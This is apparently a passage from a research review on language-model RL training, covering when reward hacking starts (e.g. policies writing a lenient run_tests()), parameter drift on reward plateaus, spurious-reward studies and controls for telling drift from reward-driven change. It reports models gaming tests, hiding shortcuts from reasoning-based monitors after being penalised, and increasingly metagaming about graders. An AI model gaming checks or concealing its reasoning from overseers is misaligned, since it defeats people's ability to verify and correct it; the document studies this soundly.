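Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use a later milestone. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their dataset covers 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes and models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution but doesn't include that function. The model can therefore write its own version that accepts a wrong answer. The reward is

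0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes the real tests or the exploitable check

A correct solution and a successful hack both earn a reward of 3.5. If every rollout for a problem earns full reward, the mix of honest solutions and hacks can change without moving the reward curve, but the reward on that problem doesn't cause the change. Reward favors hacking on problems where honest attempts fail, and hacking can then spread to other problems.

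Onset marks a different stage in *SimHack* than in the rubric experiments, where it can come when only 16% of responses collect the bonus. A run in which hacking levels off at 40% of rollouts would have no onset by the *SimHack* definition, although the policy would keep hacking.

Onset times varied even between runs that differed only in their random seed, so one run poorly predicts when another will start hacking. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times, then repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onset times differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last.

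A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. The training recipe strongly affected when hacking began. More rollouts per problem could bring the onset forward, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Adding rollouts, which helped the stalled policy in *BroRL* improve again, can therefore also help a policy find an exploit. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders.

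In a second environment, the exploitable check ran only the example tests shown in the prompt. Most programs that passed only those tests were genuine attempts with mistakes, and far fewer hardcoded the example answers. But the hardcoded programs came to dominate training. Someone who looked only at the most common failures early in the run would have missed them.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking before a run starts. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It learns from a few small runs how each outcome changes those probabilities, both for the same problem and for others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. That average includes a recipe with a low learning rate whose error is exactly zero, probably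 because hacking never took over in most of its runs and the researchers count the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%, still about half the error from using five real runs.

They also used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the training problems. In real runs, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these than with four more ordinary orders, although the problems and the exploit were the same. A late onset may therefore reflect a lucky seed or a favorable order more than a policy that is less prone to hacking.

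### Detectors that rely on written reasoning

All these dates depend on recognizing a hack in the model's output. Measures based on a model's written reasoning are more fragile, because training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its metagaming. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

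*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions also became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

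## Movement that the reward does not steer

Many settings of a network's weights perform equally well, so the weights can keep changing after performance levels off. Fitting n training examples exactly imposes n conditions on a network's D weights, which generally leaves a set of solutions with D − n dimensions. With a billion weights and a million examples, the weights could change in 999 million independent directions without making performance worse.

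Noise can move the network within this set. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random sample of the data, so updates vary even when their average is zero.

### Drift along the floor of a valley

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyzes this movement for small learning rates. The loss, which training lowers, can be pictured as height in a landscape where the best solutions form the floor of a valley. Noise pushes the network up the sides, and the gradient pulls it back. With learning rate η, these fluctuations settle into a steady pattern in about 1/η steps, while substantial movement along the floor takes about 1/η² steps. At η = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with a million, though the exact numbers depend on the loss and the noise.

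It is surprising that this slow movement can have a consistent direction, since the gradient is zero everywhere on the floor. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, explain it with the loss (xy)², which is zero wherever y = 0. At a small distance y from that floor, one step of gradient descent changes the two weights by

change in x = −2η · x · y²

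change in y = −2η · x² · y

Noise makes y positive about as often as negative, so the changes in y cancel out over time. But y² is positive either way, so every deviation moves x toward zero, where the valley is flatter. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, typical deviations are about √η in size. Their square is about η, and multiplying by the learning rate η gives a drift of about η² per step.

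The loss curve may not show any of this. If every update includes random noise with standard deviation σ, y² averages about σ²/(4ηx²), so the average loss is about σ²/(4η) regardless of x. As x shrinks, the noise carries y further from the floor, which offsets the gentler slope.

The direction of the drift depends on the kind of noise. Random errors in the target values make SGD drift toward solutions with less total curvature. In other cases the drift has no preferred direction. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) studied a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Rotating the activity of its hidden layer doesn't change the network's output if the output weights rotate to match. They found that the gradient keeps deviations from the set of best solutions bounded, but nothing opposes movement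 along the set, so the hidden activity rotates at random.

The noise in this network exists only because a penalty on large weights keeps the network from fitting each example exactly. In the paper's equations, the noise at the solution is proportional to the penalty. Without the penalty, every example would have a gradient of zero and the drift would stop.

### Three phases of noisy learning

Ratzon and colleagues wanted to explain representational drift, in which an animal's neurons gradually change what they respond to even though its surroundings stay the same. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. They added noise to every update and kept training long after the loss had flattened.

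Many hidden units came to respond to particular positions in the corridor. During the plateau, more and more units stopped responding to any input, while those still active became more informative about position. The predictions stayed equally good. Ratzon and colleagues divide the process into three phases:

| Phase | Duration | Performance | Activity statistics, such as the share of active units | What individual units respond to |
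|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Short | Changing | Changing | Changing |
| Directed drift | Long | Stable | Changing | Changing |
| Drift without direction | Endless | Stable | Stable | Changing |

The phases overlap. All three kinds of change happen at once, but at such different speeds that one of them usually dominates.

Noise, rather than the task, gives directed drift its consistent direction. Networks with many or few active units predict equally well, but a silent unit stays silent when its weights change slightly. Solutions with many silent units are therefore flatter, and the noise moves the network toward them. An engineer could mistake the resulting steady fall in the share of active units during a plateau for continued learning of the task.

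Nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activation functions and learning rules showed fast learning followed by slow, directed drift. Changing the noise level changed the speed of the drift by orders of magnitude, but networks with otherwise identical settings ended up equally sparse. When the noise was in the target values instead of the weights, fewer units fell completely silent, but activity still became sparser. Recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats, made by four laboratories, also show that as the animals get used to a place, fewer cells are active and the active ones are more informative. These recordings are consistent with the theory but don't show that the brain works this way.

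In the most useful control, gradient descent without noise, the network stopped changing once it had converged. With Adam and RMSprop, two common optimizers, it kept drifting even without added noise. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that the way these optimizers rescale gradients acts as noise near the best solutions.

A steady trend can also appear when no force favors it. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, modeled drift as a purely random walk among weights that produce the same output. A unit is silent for any input below its threshold and saturates at its maximum output for any input above a certain level, so many different weights produce silent or saturated units. Intermediate outputs require more specific weights. When the model allowed large weights, the random walk spent most of its time at solutions with many silent or saturated units because there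 were more of them. Other limits on the weights favored other solutions. Similarly, if a math problem has far more long correct solutions than short ones, a policy wandering at random among them could start to write longer answers.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

These networks are small and were trained without a reward on a fixed distribution of data. Their equally good solutions differ mainly inside the network. A policy trained with a pass-or-fail reward generates its own data, and two policies with the same score can behave very differently. Drift can therefore be more visible in such a policy, and each change in its behavior also changes the next batch of training data.

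The source of the noise also differs. When every rollout in a GRPO group passes, the reward term adds no noise, although *PowerAtlas* (2026) notes that the KL penalty may still contribute a gradient. The reward term therefore produces less noise as the success rate approaches 100%, much as the noise in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network would vanish without its penalty.

But the noise fades more slowly than the signal. Suppose a policy opens half its answers with "First" and half with "Let", one weight controls this choice, and the choice doesn't affect success. If the advantage is the reward minus the success rate p, each rollout pushes this weight by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of ½√(p(1 − p)). In the one-weight model, the average push toward a higher success rate is p(1 − p), which shrinks faster than this standard deviation as p approaches 1.

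| Success rate | Average push toward success | Random push on the opening word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.050 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Larger batches shrink the random push by the same factor in every row. Late in a plateau, a larger share of the policy's movement is random, although the random push and the push from the reward are both small.

Grading errors can sustain the noise. If a checker rejects 1% of correct answers at random, about 7.7% of groups of eight will be mixed even when the policy never makes a mistake. The advantages in those groups contain no information about which answers are right. Real checkers can be much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected answers at a rate of 10.4% on MATH-500. However, many such errors depend on formatting,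 and a policy can learn to avoid those.

The time scales from the theory don't transfer directly to language-model training. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which makes 1/η² a trillion steps, while RL runs last thousands. Language-model training also uses Adam, which changes the size of the steps. The theory shows that a policy can drift on a plateau, but not how far it will drift in a given run.

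### Policy churn

Agents that play Atari video games can change rapidly while their performance stays constant. These agents estimate the value of each action and normally choose the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes.

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" (Schaul et al., 2022) measured how often a single update changes an agent's greedy action, the one it estimates to have the highest value. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of game states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. In Pong,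 it still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing.

These figures count every switch, including switches back. If two actions are almost equally good, the greedy action can alternate between them for the whole run without any lasting change in the policy. High churn is therefore evidence that the policy's individual action choices are unstable, but not that the policy is drifting away from its earlier behavior.

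Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes of the churn. Most switches were between actions with different effects, so interchangeable actions did not explain it. Churn stayed high when the agent trained on a fixed set of data, and also when they replaced its moving targets with the returns it actually received. It fell when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action and the others, and sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They conclude that the likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same spillover to states outside the training batch and argues that changes in the value estimates and changes in the policy reinforce each other.

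Some of this churn is useful. Agents normally explore by taking occasional random actions, but in many games the agents learned well without random actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed them and also had the agent act only on a rarely updated copy of its network, performance collapsed in most games. The changes in the greedy action had evidently been providing the exploration.

A language model trained with a policy gradient should churn less than an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If two actions have estimated values of 1.000 and 0.999, raising the lower one by 0.002 flips the greedy action. If a policy instead computes its probabilities from those numbers, the same change moves each probability by only about 0.05 percentage points. Schaul and colleagues report only one preliminary result for agents with such policies, and it hints that churn may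 be high in some of them. Flips could also appear when engineers test a language model by always taking its most likely next token, because a small change early in a response can alter everything after it.

### Training on random rewards

Language models can also improve when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points and rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

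If the random reward is a fair coin toss, the expected training reward is 0.5 at every step whatever the policy does, so the reward curve is flat. The expected advantage of every response is zero, so on average the reward favors none of them. The model's behavior still changes a great deal. In the sail-problem experiments, an entropy bonus without any reward also raised accuracy on this benchmark. Researchers disagree about what produces the gains from random rewards.

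Shao and colleagues point to clipping as a possible cause. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's earlier probability, so a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it. Clipping therefore removes some of the random increases for rare tokens but none for very common ones, which could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing Python code, which it doesn't run. According to a summary of the study, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% whatever the reward, and accuracy rose with it. Llama and OLMo models either didn't write code or did worse when they did.

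Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer test, LiveMathBench. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards gave steady gains but random ones gave no reliable improvement. They also found that Qwen's official chat format lowers its starting score considerably, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format.

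In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. During training on incorrect rewards, the model assigned increasing probability to MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text of the problems and answers. They copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one and found that layers 18 to 20 were especially important for the gains. Scaling certain neurons in this part of the network could strengthen or weaken the effect. But they counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. Also, unlike random rewards, incorrect rewards consistently favor particular answers.

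Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That calculation doesn't settle the question, because small updates in a constant direction can eventually outweigh large ones that average zero. Their experiments are better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoner rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Clipping did affect entropy, which fell with clipping and rose without it.

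Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are correct. With n correct rollouts in a group of G, they define the damage as the total advantage that correct rollouts lose compared with true rewards, and show that it averages

n(G − n) / G

For a group of 16, n(G − n)/G is 4 when 8 rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also the total advantage the correct rollouts would have received under true rewards. Under random rewards, that total is zero on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

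In the newest study in the dispute, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) test this explanation directly. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic, so the model could not have memorized them.

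| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so the number of correct rollouts can't be the whole explanation. Memorized answers can't fully explain it either. Mao and colleagues think that random updates can bring out abilities the model already has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

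The effect is less dependable than the best runs suggest. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of OLMo-2's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. Undirected movement alone could produce some of the average gains, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may only be learning a more reliable way of producing answers.

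Gupta and Joshi call the cause an open question and note that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Contamination and formatting probably explain much of the result for Qwen on MATH-500, but not the gains on new arithmetic. Clipping may contribute in some runs but isn't necessary. Whatever the cause, the reward did not identify the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that with independent random rewards, training would proceed the same way if different answers counted as correct.

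### Optimizer and numerical effects

The optimizer determines how far a given gradient moves the weights. Adam computes each step roughly as

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. If all gradients become a thousand times smaller, m and √v eventually shrink equally and the steps return to their former size, unless the gradients are so small that ε dominates. This applies to noise as well as to signal. When the gradient is pure noise, a weight moves about η√N over N steps, however weak the noise is. When the gradient always has the same sign and size, the weight moves about ηN, which is a hundred times as far after 10,000 steps.

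Adam's rescaling takes time. With a common setting, v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. If the gradients suddenly become a hundred times smaller, v takes about 9,200 steps to adjust fully, and after 2,000 steps the updates are still less than 3% of their original size. If v keeps only 95% per step, the adjustment takes about 180 steps. Whether Adam amplifies small gradients on a plateau therefore depends on this setting and on how long the plateau lasts.

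Momentum, the averaging in m, lets the weights keep moving after the gradient has vanished. If m keeps 90% of its value per step, the remaining movement totals about nine times the size of the last step. Most of it happens within 22 steps, so momentum can't sustain a change for hundreds of steps. Weight decay can keep moving the weights in a consistent direction for that long, but its effect is tiny at learning rates as small as the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

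Rounding can hide small weight changes until they accumulate. Many systems generate rollouts with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. A step of one millionth changes a weight of 0.01 by 0.01%, so the rounded weight usually stays the same. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these steps add up, and the rounded weight jumps when the precise one crosses a rounding boundary.

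RL systems also often use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients. Even with the same weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they round numbers or order calculations differently. Suppose the log-probability of each token differs by 0.001. Over a 10,000-token response, differences with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, which changes the probability of the whole response by roughly 10%. If all the differences had the same sign, they would add up to 10, which changes that probability by a factor of about 22,000.

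The policy gradient formula assumes that the rollouts come from the policy being updated. When they come from a slightly different one, the average update no longer points exactly toward higher reward. The mismatch can also trigger clipping on the first update of a batch, if the software compares the new probabilities with those recorded during sampling. It can't create a reward term in groups where every rollout earns the same reward, though it can distort the KL penalty there. Engineers can correct the bias by weighting each rollout by its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, but for long responses these ratios vary so much that the correction adds noise.

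## How to tell reward-driven change from drift

Suppose a policy's answers have grown by 200 tokens since its reward leveled off. The cause could be the reward, the way the loss weights tokens, an entropy bonus or noise. An engineer can narrow down the causes by checking which answers earned more reward, tracking how the growth builds over time, and repeating the run with one possible cause removed.

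### The covariance rule

Take a single prompt, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η · A(y)), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Here A is the advantage and η is the step size. Let f be any measurable property of a response, such as its length or whether it mentions a grader. If E stands for an average over the old policy, the new average of f is

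E[f · exp(ηA)] / E[exp(ηA)]

When η is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA. Substituting this and dropping terms in η² gives

change in the average of f ≈ η · (E[fA] − E[f] · E[A]) = η · Cov(f, A)

The update therefore favors a trait in proportion to its covariance with the advantage. It does not directly select for a trait uncorrelated with the advantage.

Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives it for a population whose members pass on their traits unchanged, in which case the change in the average trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) stresses that the covariance describes only the part of evolutionary change that comes from selection. The full equation has a second term for changes in the traits themselves. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias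 law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies both terms to learning algorithms.

The covariance has to be computed across attempts at the same problem. Hard problems tend to produce long answers and many failures, so long answers can fail more often across the whole training log even if length makes no difference on any one problem. Using GRPO's advantages instead of raw rewards avoids this confusion, because the advantages average zero within each group of attempts at a problem.

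### A nearly solved problem

Suppose 98% of responses to a problem succeed, with an average length of 1,000 tokens, and 2% fail, with an average of 1,500. The overall average is 1,010 tokens. With a pass-or-fail reward, the covariance between length and reward is

0.98 × 0.02 × (1,000 − 1,500) = −9.8 tokens

so an update shortens the average response by about 9.8η tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, makes this about seven times as fast. But the total can't exceed 10 tokens. Every success has the same advantage, so the update multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their average length at 1,000. Even when every failure is gone, the overall average has only fallen from 1,010 to 1,000.

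More generally, this kind of selection can move a trait's average only as far as its average among the successes. A shift of 200 tokens on this problem must therefore come from how the loss weights tokens, training on other problems, auxiliary terms such as an entropy bonus, or drift. Direct selection would make the responses shorter, so it can't explain an increase in length.

The assumption that failures are longer is realistic. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, even among attempts at the same problem. *R²PO* (2026) found that correct answers averaged 212 tokens and wrong ones 281 in a small sample of grade-school problems. At those lengths and a 10% failure rate, removing every failure would shorten the average answer by about 7 tokens.

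### Where the rule breaks for neural networks

The derivation assumes that an update can change the probability of each response independently. In a neural network it can't, because the same weights produce all the responses. If one weight influences the length of every answer, an update that makes long failures less likely also shortens the successes. The total change can then exceed 10 tokens even though the reward on this problem drives all of it.

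The same sharing connects different problems. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, write down the effect for a policy whose easy problems no longer produce any advantages. To first order, the log-probability of a token in an easy answer changes by

η · ρ · (gradient of that log-probability) · (average update direction from hard problems)

where ρ is the share of hard problems and the last dot is a dot product between two directions in weight space. The product is zero only if the directions are perpendicular, so training on hard problems generally changes the easy answers too.

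An ordinary policy gradient also differs from the update in the derivation. Suppose a policy has a separate weight for each of four responses:

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.60 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Long, correct | 0.20 | +0.2 | +0.04 |
| Short, wrong | 0.15 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| Long, wrong | 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.04 |

A quarter of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones are long, so length is uncorrelated with the advantage. But the gradient changes each weight in proportion to the last column, which favors correct answers that are already common. The probability of a long answer falls by 0.009η, while the success rate rises by 0.032η. The covariance rule still works for this update if the last column replaces the advantage.

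The optimizer causes a further mismatch. Researchers have tested this using entropy, for which the rule takes the form

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

*No Free Lunch* (2025) derives this version for whole responses, in which entropy falls when the likelier responses also have higher advantages. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded a per-token version of the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In all five setups, it generally correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy. They suspect the cause is AdamW, which rescales the gradient in ways the derivation ignores.

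Noise in the step-by-step measurements could also weaken that correlation, and the long-run results fit the rule better. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 2.18 when they trained a Llama model only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, and 0.03 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantages. The rule fits this difference because reinforcing what the policy already tends to write makes it more certain. The covariance is therefore a better guide to the direction of change over many steps than to the size of the change at any one step.

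### Trend against the square root of time

Directed change also grows faster than random drift. A steady push moves a trait in proportion to the number of steps N, while random steps typically add up in proportion to √N because they partly cancel.

Suppose a trend adds 0.5 tokens per step to the average response, and noise moves the average by about 20 tokens per step in a random direction. After N steps, the trend has contributed 0.5N tokens and the noise typically 20√N. The two are equal when

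N = (20 / 0.5)² = 1,600 steps

at which point each amounts to 800 tokens. Before that, noise usually hides the trend in a single run. Averaging over several seeds helps because the trend is the same in every run, while the random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

| Steps | Trend (tokens) | Typical drift, one run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
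| 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |

With four seeds, the trend equals the noise after 400 steps, and with 16 seeds after 100. For reasonable confidence, the trend should be at least twice the noise. That takes 6,400 steps in one run, 1,600 steps in each of four runs, or 400 in each of 16. The total number of steps is the same in each case, so extra seeds save time but not computing power. These figures assume that the engineer knows the size of the noise. If the engineer has to estimate it from the final values of four runs, each run needs about 4,000 steps.

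The 20-token change must also come from a change in the policy. If the average length varies only because each batch contains different problems, the variation doesn't accumulate. Engineers can check this by testing checkpoints on a fixed set of problems and computing the average squared change in length between checkpoints a given number of steps apart. When the interval doubles, the average squared change stays the same for pure measurement noise, doubles for a random walk and quadruples for a steady trend.

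Drift and reward-driven change can both slow over time, which makes them harder to tell apart. A KL penalty can pull a drifting policy back so that its movement levels off, and a directed change slows as it approaches a limit. Even a clear trend doesn't show that the reward caused it. In simulations by Ratzon and colleagues, noise alone pushed nearly every network toward sparser activity with no gain in performance.

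### Control runs

To find the cause, an engineer can start several runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing in each. Published comparisons don't always isolate a single change. Tang and colleagues credit the second stage of their training with preventing uncontrolled growth in response length, but they began that stage by changing the loss weighting, removing the KL penalty and restarting from a newly fine-tuned model.

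Shuffling the rewards within each group tests whether the change depends on which responses earned them. Every group keeps the same number of passes and failures, so the advantages are as large as before, but on average they no longer favor any trait. If the change persists, noise or another term in the loss is probably responsible.

Coin-toss rewards are a cruder control on a plateau because they add a great deal of noise that the original run didn't have. At a 98% success rate, about 15% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, and coin-toss rewards raise that to 99%.

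Either control can also change the data. Once the reward no longer supports correct answers, the policy may start to fail more often, which changes the next batch. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by training on stored responses. Their runs also varied widely, so a single control run isn't enough.

In a run without the reward term, only the KL penalty, entropy bonus and weight decay change the policy. Comparing this run with the shuffled-reward run shows what reward noise contributes. If the loss has no other terms, the policy doesn't change, so this control is uninformative.

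Neither control separates the effect of the reward from that of a length bias in the loss. GRPO's division by response length favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, and shuffling removes this bias along with everything else that depends on the advantages. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the two effects and describes a vision-language model whose responses grew longer when it trained on two datasets but became much shorter when it trained on only one of them. The algorithm was the same, so the data must have mattered, but the difference could have come from the reward or from the loss's bias, whose direction depends on how many answers are wrong. Separating the two effects requires changing the loss while keeping the data and rewards the same.

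Reversing the reward for a trait shows how strongly the trait responds to reward. An engineer can add a small bonus for the trait in one run and an equal penalty in another. If the trait changes by a with the bonus and by b with the penalty, then for small changes

effect of the bonus = (a − b) / 2

effect of everything else = (a + b) / 2

If a trait increases by 30 with the bonus and by 10 with the penalty, the bonus accounts for 10 and other causes for 20. The other causes include the original reward, so this control can't replace shuffling.

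All of these runs need to be repeated with several seeds, each with a different order of training problems, because a shared order could push every run the same way. If a trait has no preferred direction, it will still move the same way in every run 12.5% of the time with four seeds, and about 3% of the time with six.

### Testing the growth of answers to solved problems

A changing set of solved problems might explain some of the length inertia Tang and colleagues observed. Like Wu and colleagues, Wan and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the set of problems fixed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems and tracked test problems it solved in at least 28 of 32 attempts. Accuracy on these stayed about level while the responses kept getting longer.

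The excess is the percentage by which average length exceeds the shortest average length at any checkpoint that was accurate enough. Because the baseline is the shortest such checkpoint, random fluctuation alone would produce some excess. But on the problems that the model could solve before training, the excess rose from 21.0% at step 240 to 42.9% at step 400. If it had grown with the square root of time since the start, it would have reached only about 27%. The excess also roughly doubled or more on four other sets of solved problems, but these sets come from the same run, so they don't count as repeated seeds.

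Wan and colleagues also varied the training. In one run they used only problems that the original model solved in at most half of its attempts. In another they doubled the response cap from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens at step 300. The table shows the results at step 400.

| Training | Excess length on initially solved problems (%) | Overall accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 42.9 | 11.8 |
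| Hard problems only | 53.9 | 11.8 |
| All problems, cap doubled at step 300 | 33.7 | 12.6 |

Training on hard problems alone didn't improve overall accuracy further, but it caused the most growth in response length on easy problems, as expected if longer reasoning spreads through shared weights. However, hard problems also produce more mixed groups and failures, which could increase noise and strengthen any length bias in the loss. A run on solved problems alone would be a useful comparison.

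In another experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the model to imitate a running average of its own recent versions whenever every attempt at a problem succeeded. The excess length on easy problems fell from 19.0% to −3.7%, while accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.2% and responses to hard problems got longer. The model therefore didn't need the extra length on easy problems to maintain its accuracy.

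They came closest to reversing the reward in a search task, where a length penalty cut the excess from 31.4% to 1.2% but lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 22.6%. This shows that reward can control length, but not that the original reward caused the growth. Responses also grew longer during Wu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, which used no reward.

The main comparisons in these two studies don't include shuffled rewards, a run without the reward term or repeated seeds. Wang and colleagues did remove the reward term in their sail-problem experiments, but compared accuracy, not length. The evidence points to directed change that doesn't come from selection on the solved problems. Spillover from hard problems is the most likely cause, though a length bias in the loss could contribute.

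### Testing the rise in reasoning about the grader

The evidence on metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight, is less complete. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI ruled out longer reasoning as the explanation in one test. They also reversed an incentive, but during testing rather than training, so the result shows that the model's reasoning depends on incentives, but not that the training reward produced the metagaming.

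When a behavior changes in the same direction across repeated runs, random drift is an unlikely explanation, but the agreement doesn't show which systematic force is responsible. More recent models showed more metagaming as their training went on. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, additional capability training made models reason more about reward even after safety training, though the researchers did not study this in depth. In separate experiments, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reasoning about oversight increased in all four seeds, although the training did not reward it.

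In their belief experiments, Højmark and colleagues found a shift toward the grader in particular, not toward authorities in general, which narrows the possibilities further.

The covariance rule also suggests where a reward could have selected for this reasoning. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. If direct selection alone had caused the same rise on one training problem, at least 20.6% of the successful responses would have included the mention at the start, although only 2% of all responses did. The success rate could then have been at most 0.02 / 0.206, or about 10%. Selection this strong is possible only on problems the model usually fails, so the habit would have to start there or spread through shared weights.

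Some vocabulary changes look more like drift. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or observing it. If thinking about a grader helps the model earn reward, training would reinforce the thought, but there is no obvious reason it would favor these particular words. A count based on a fixed list of words could therefore miss part of the rise in references to graders.

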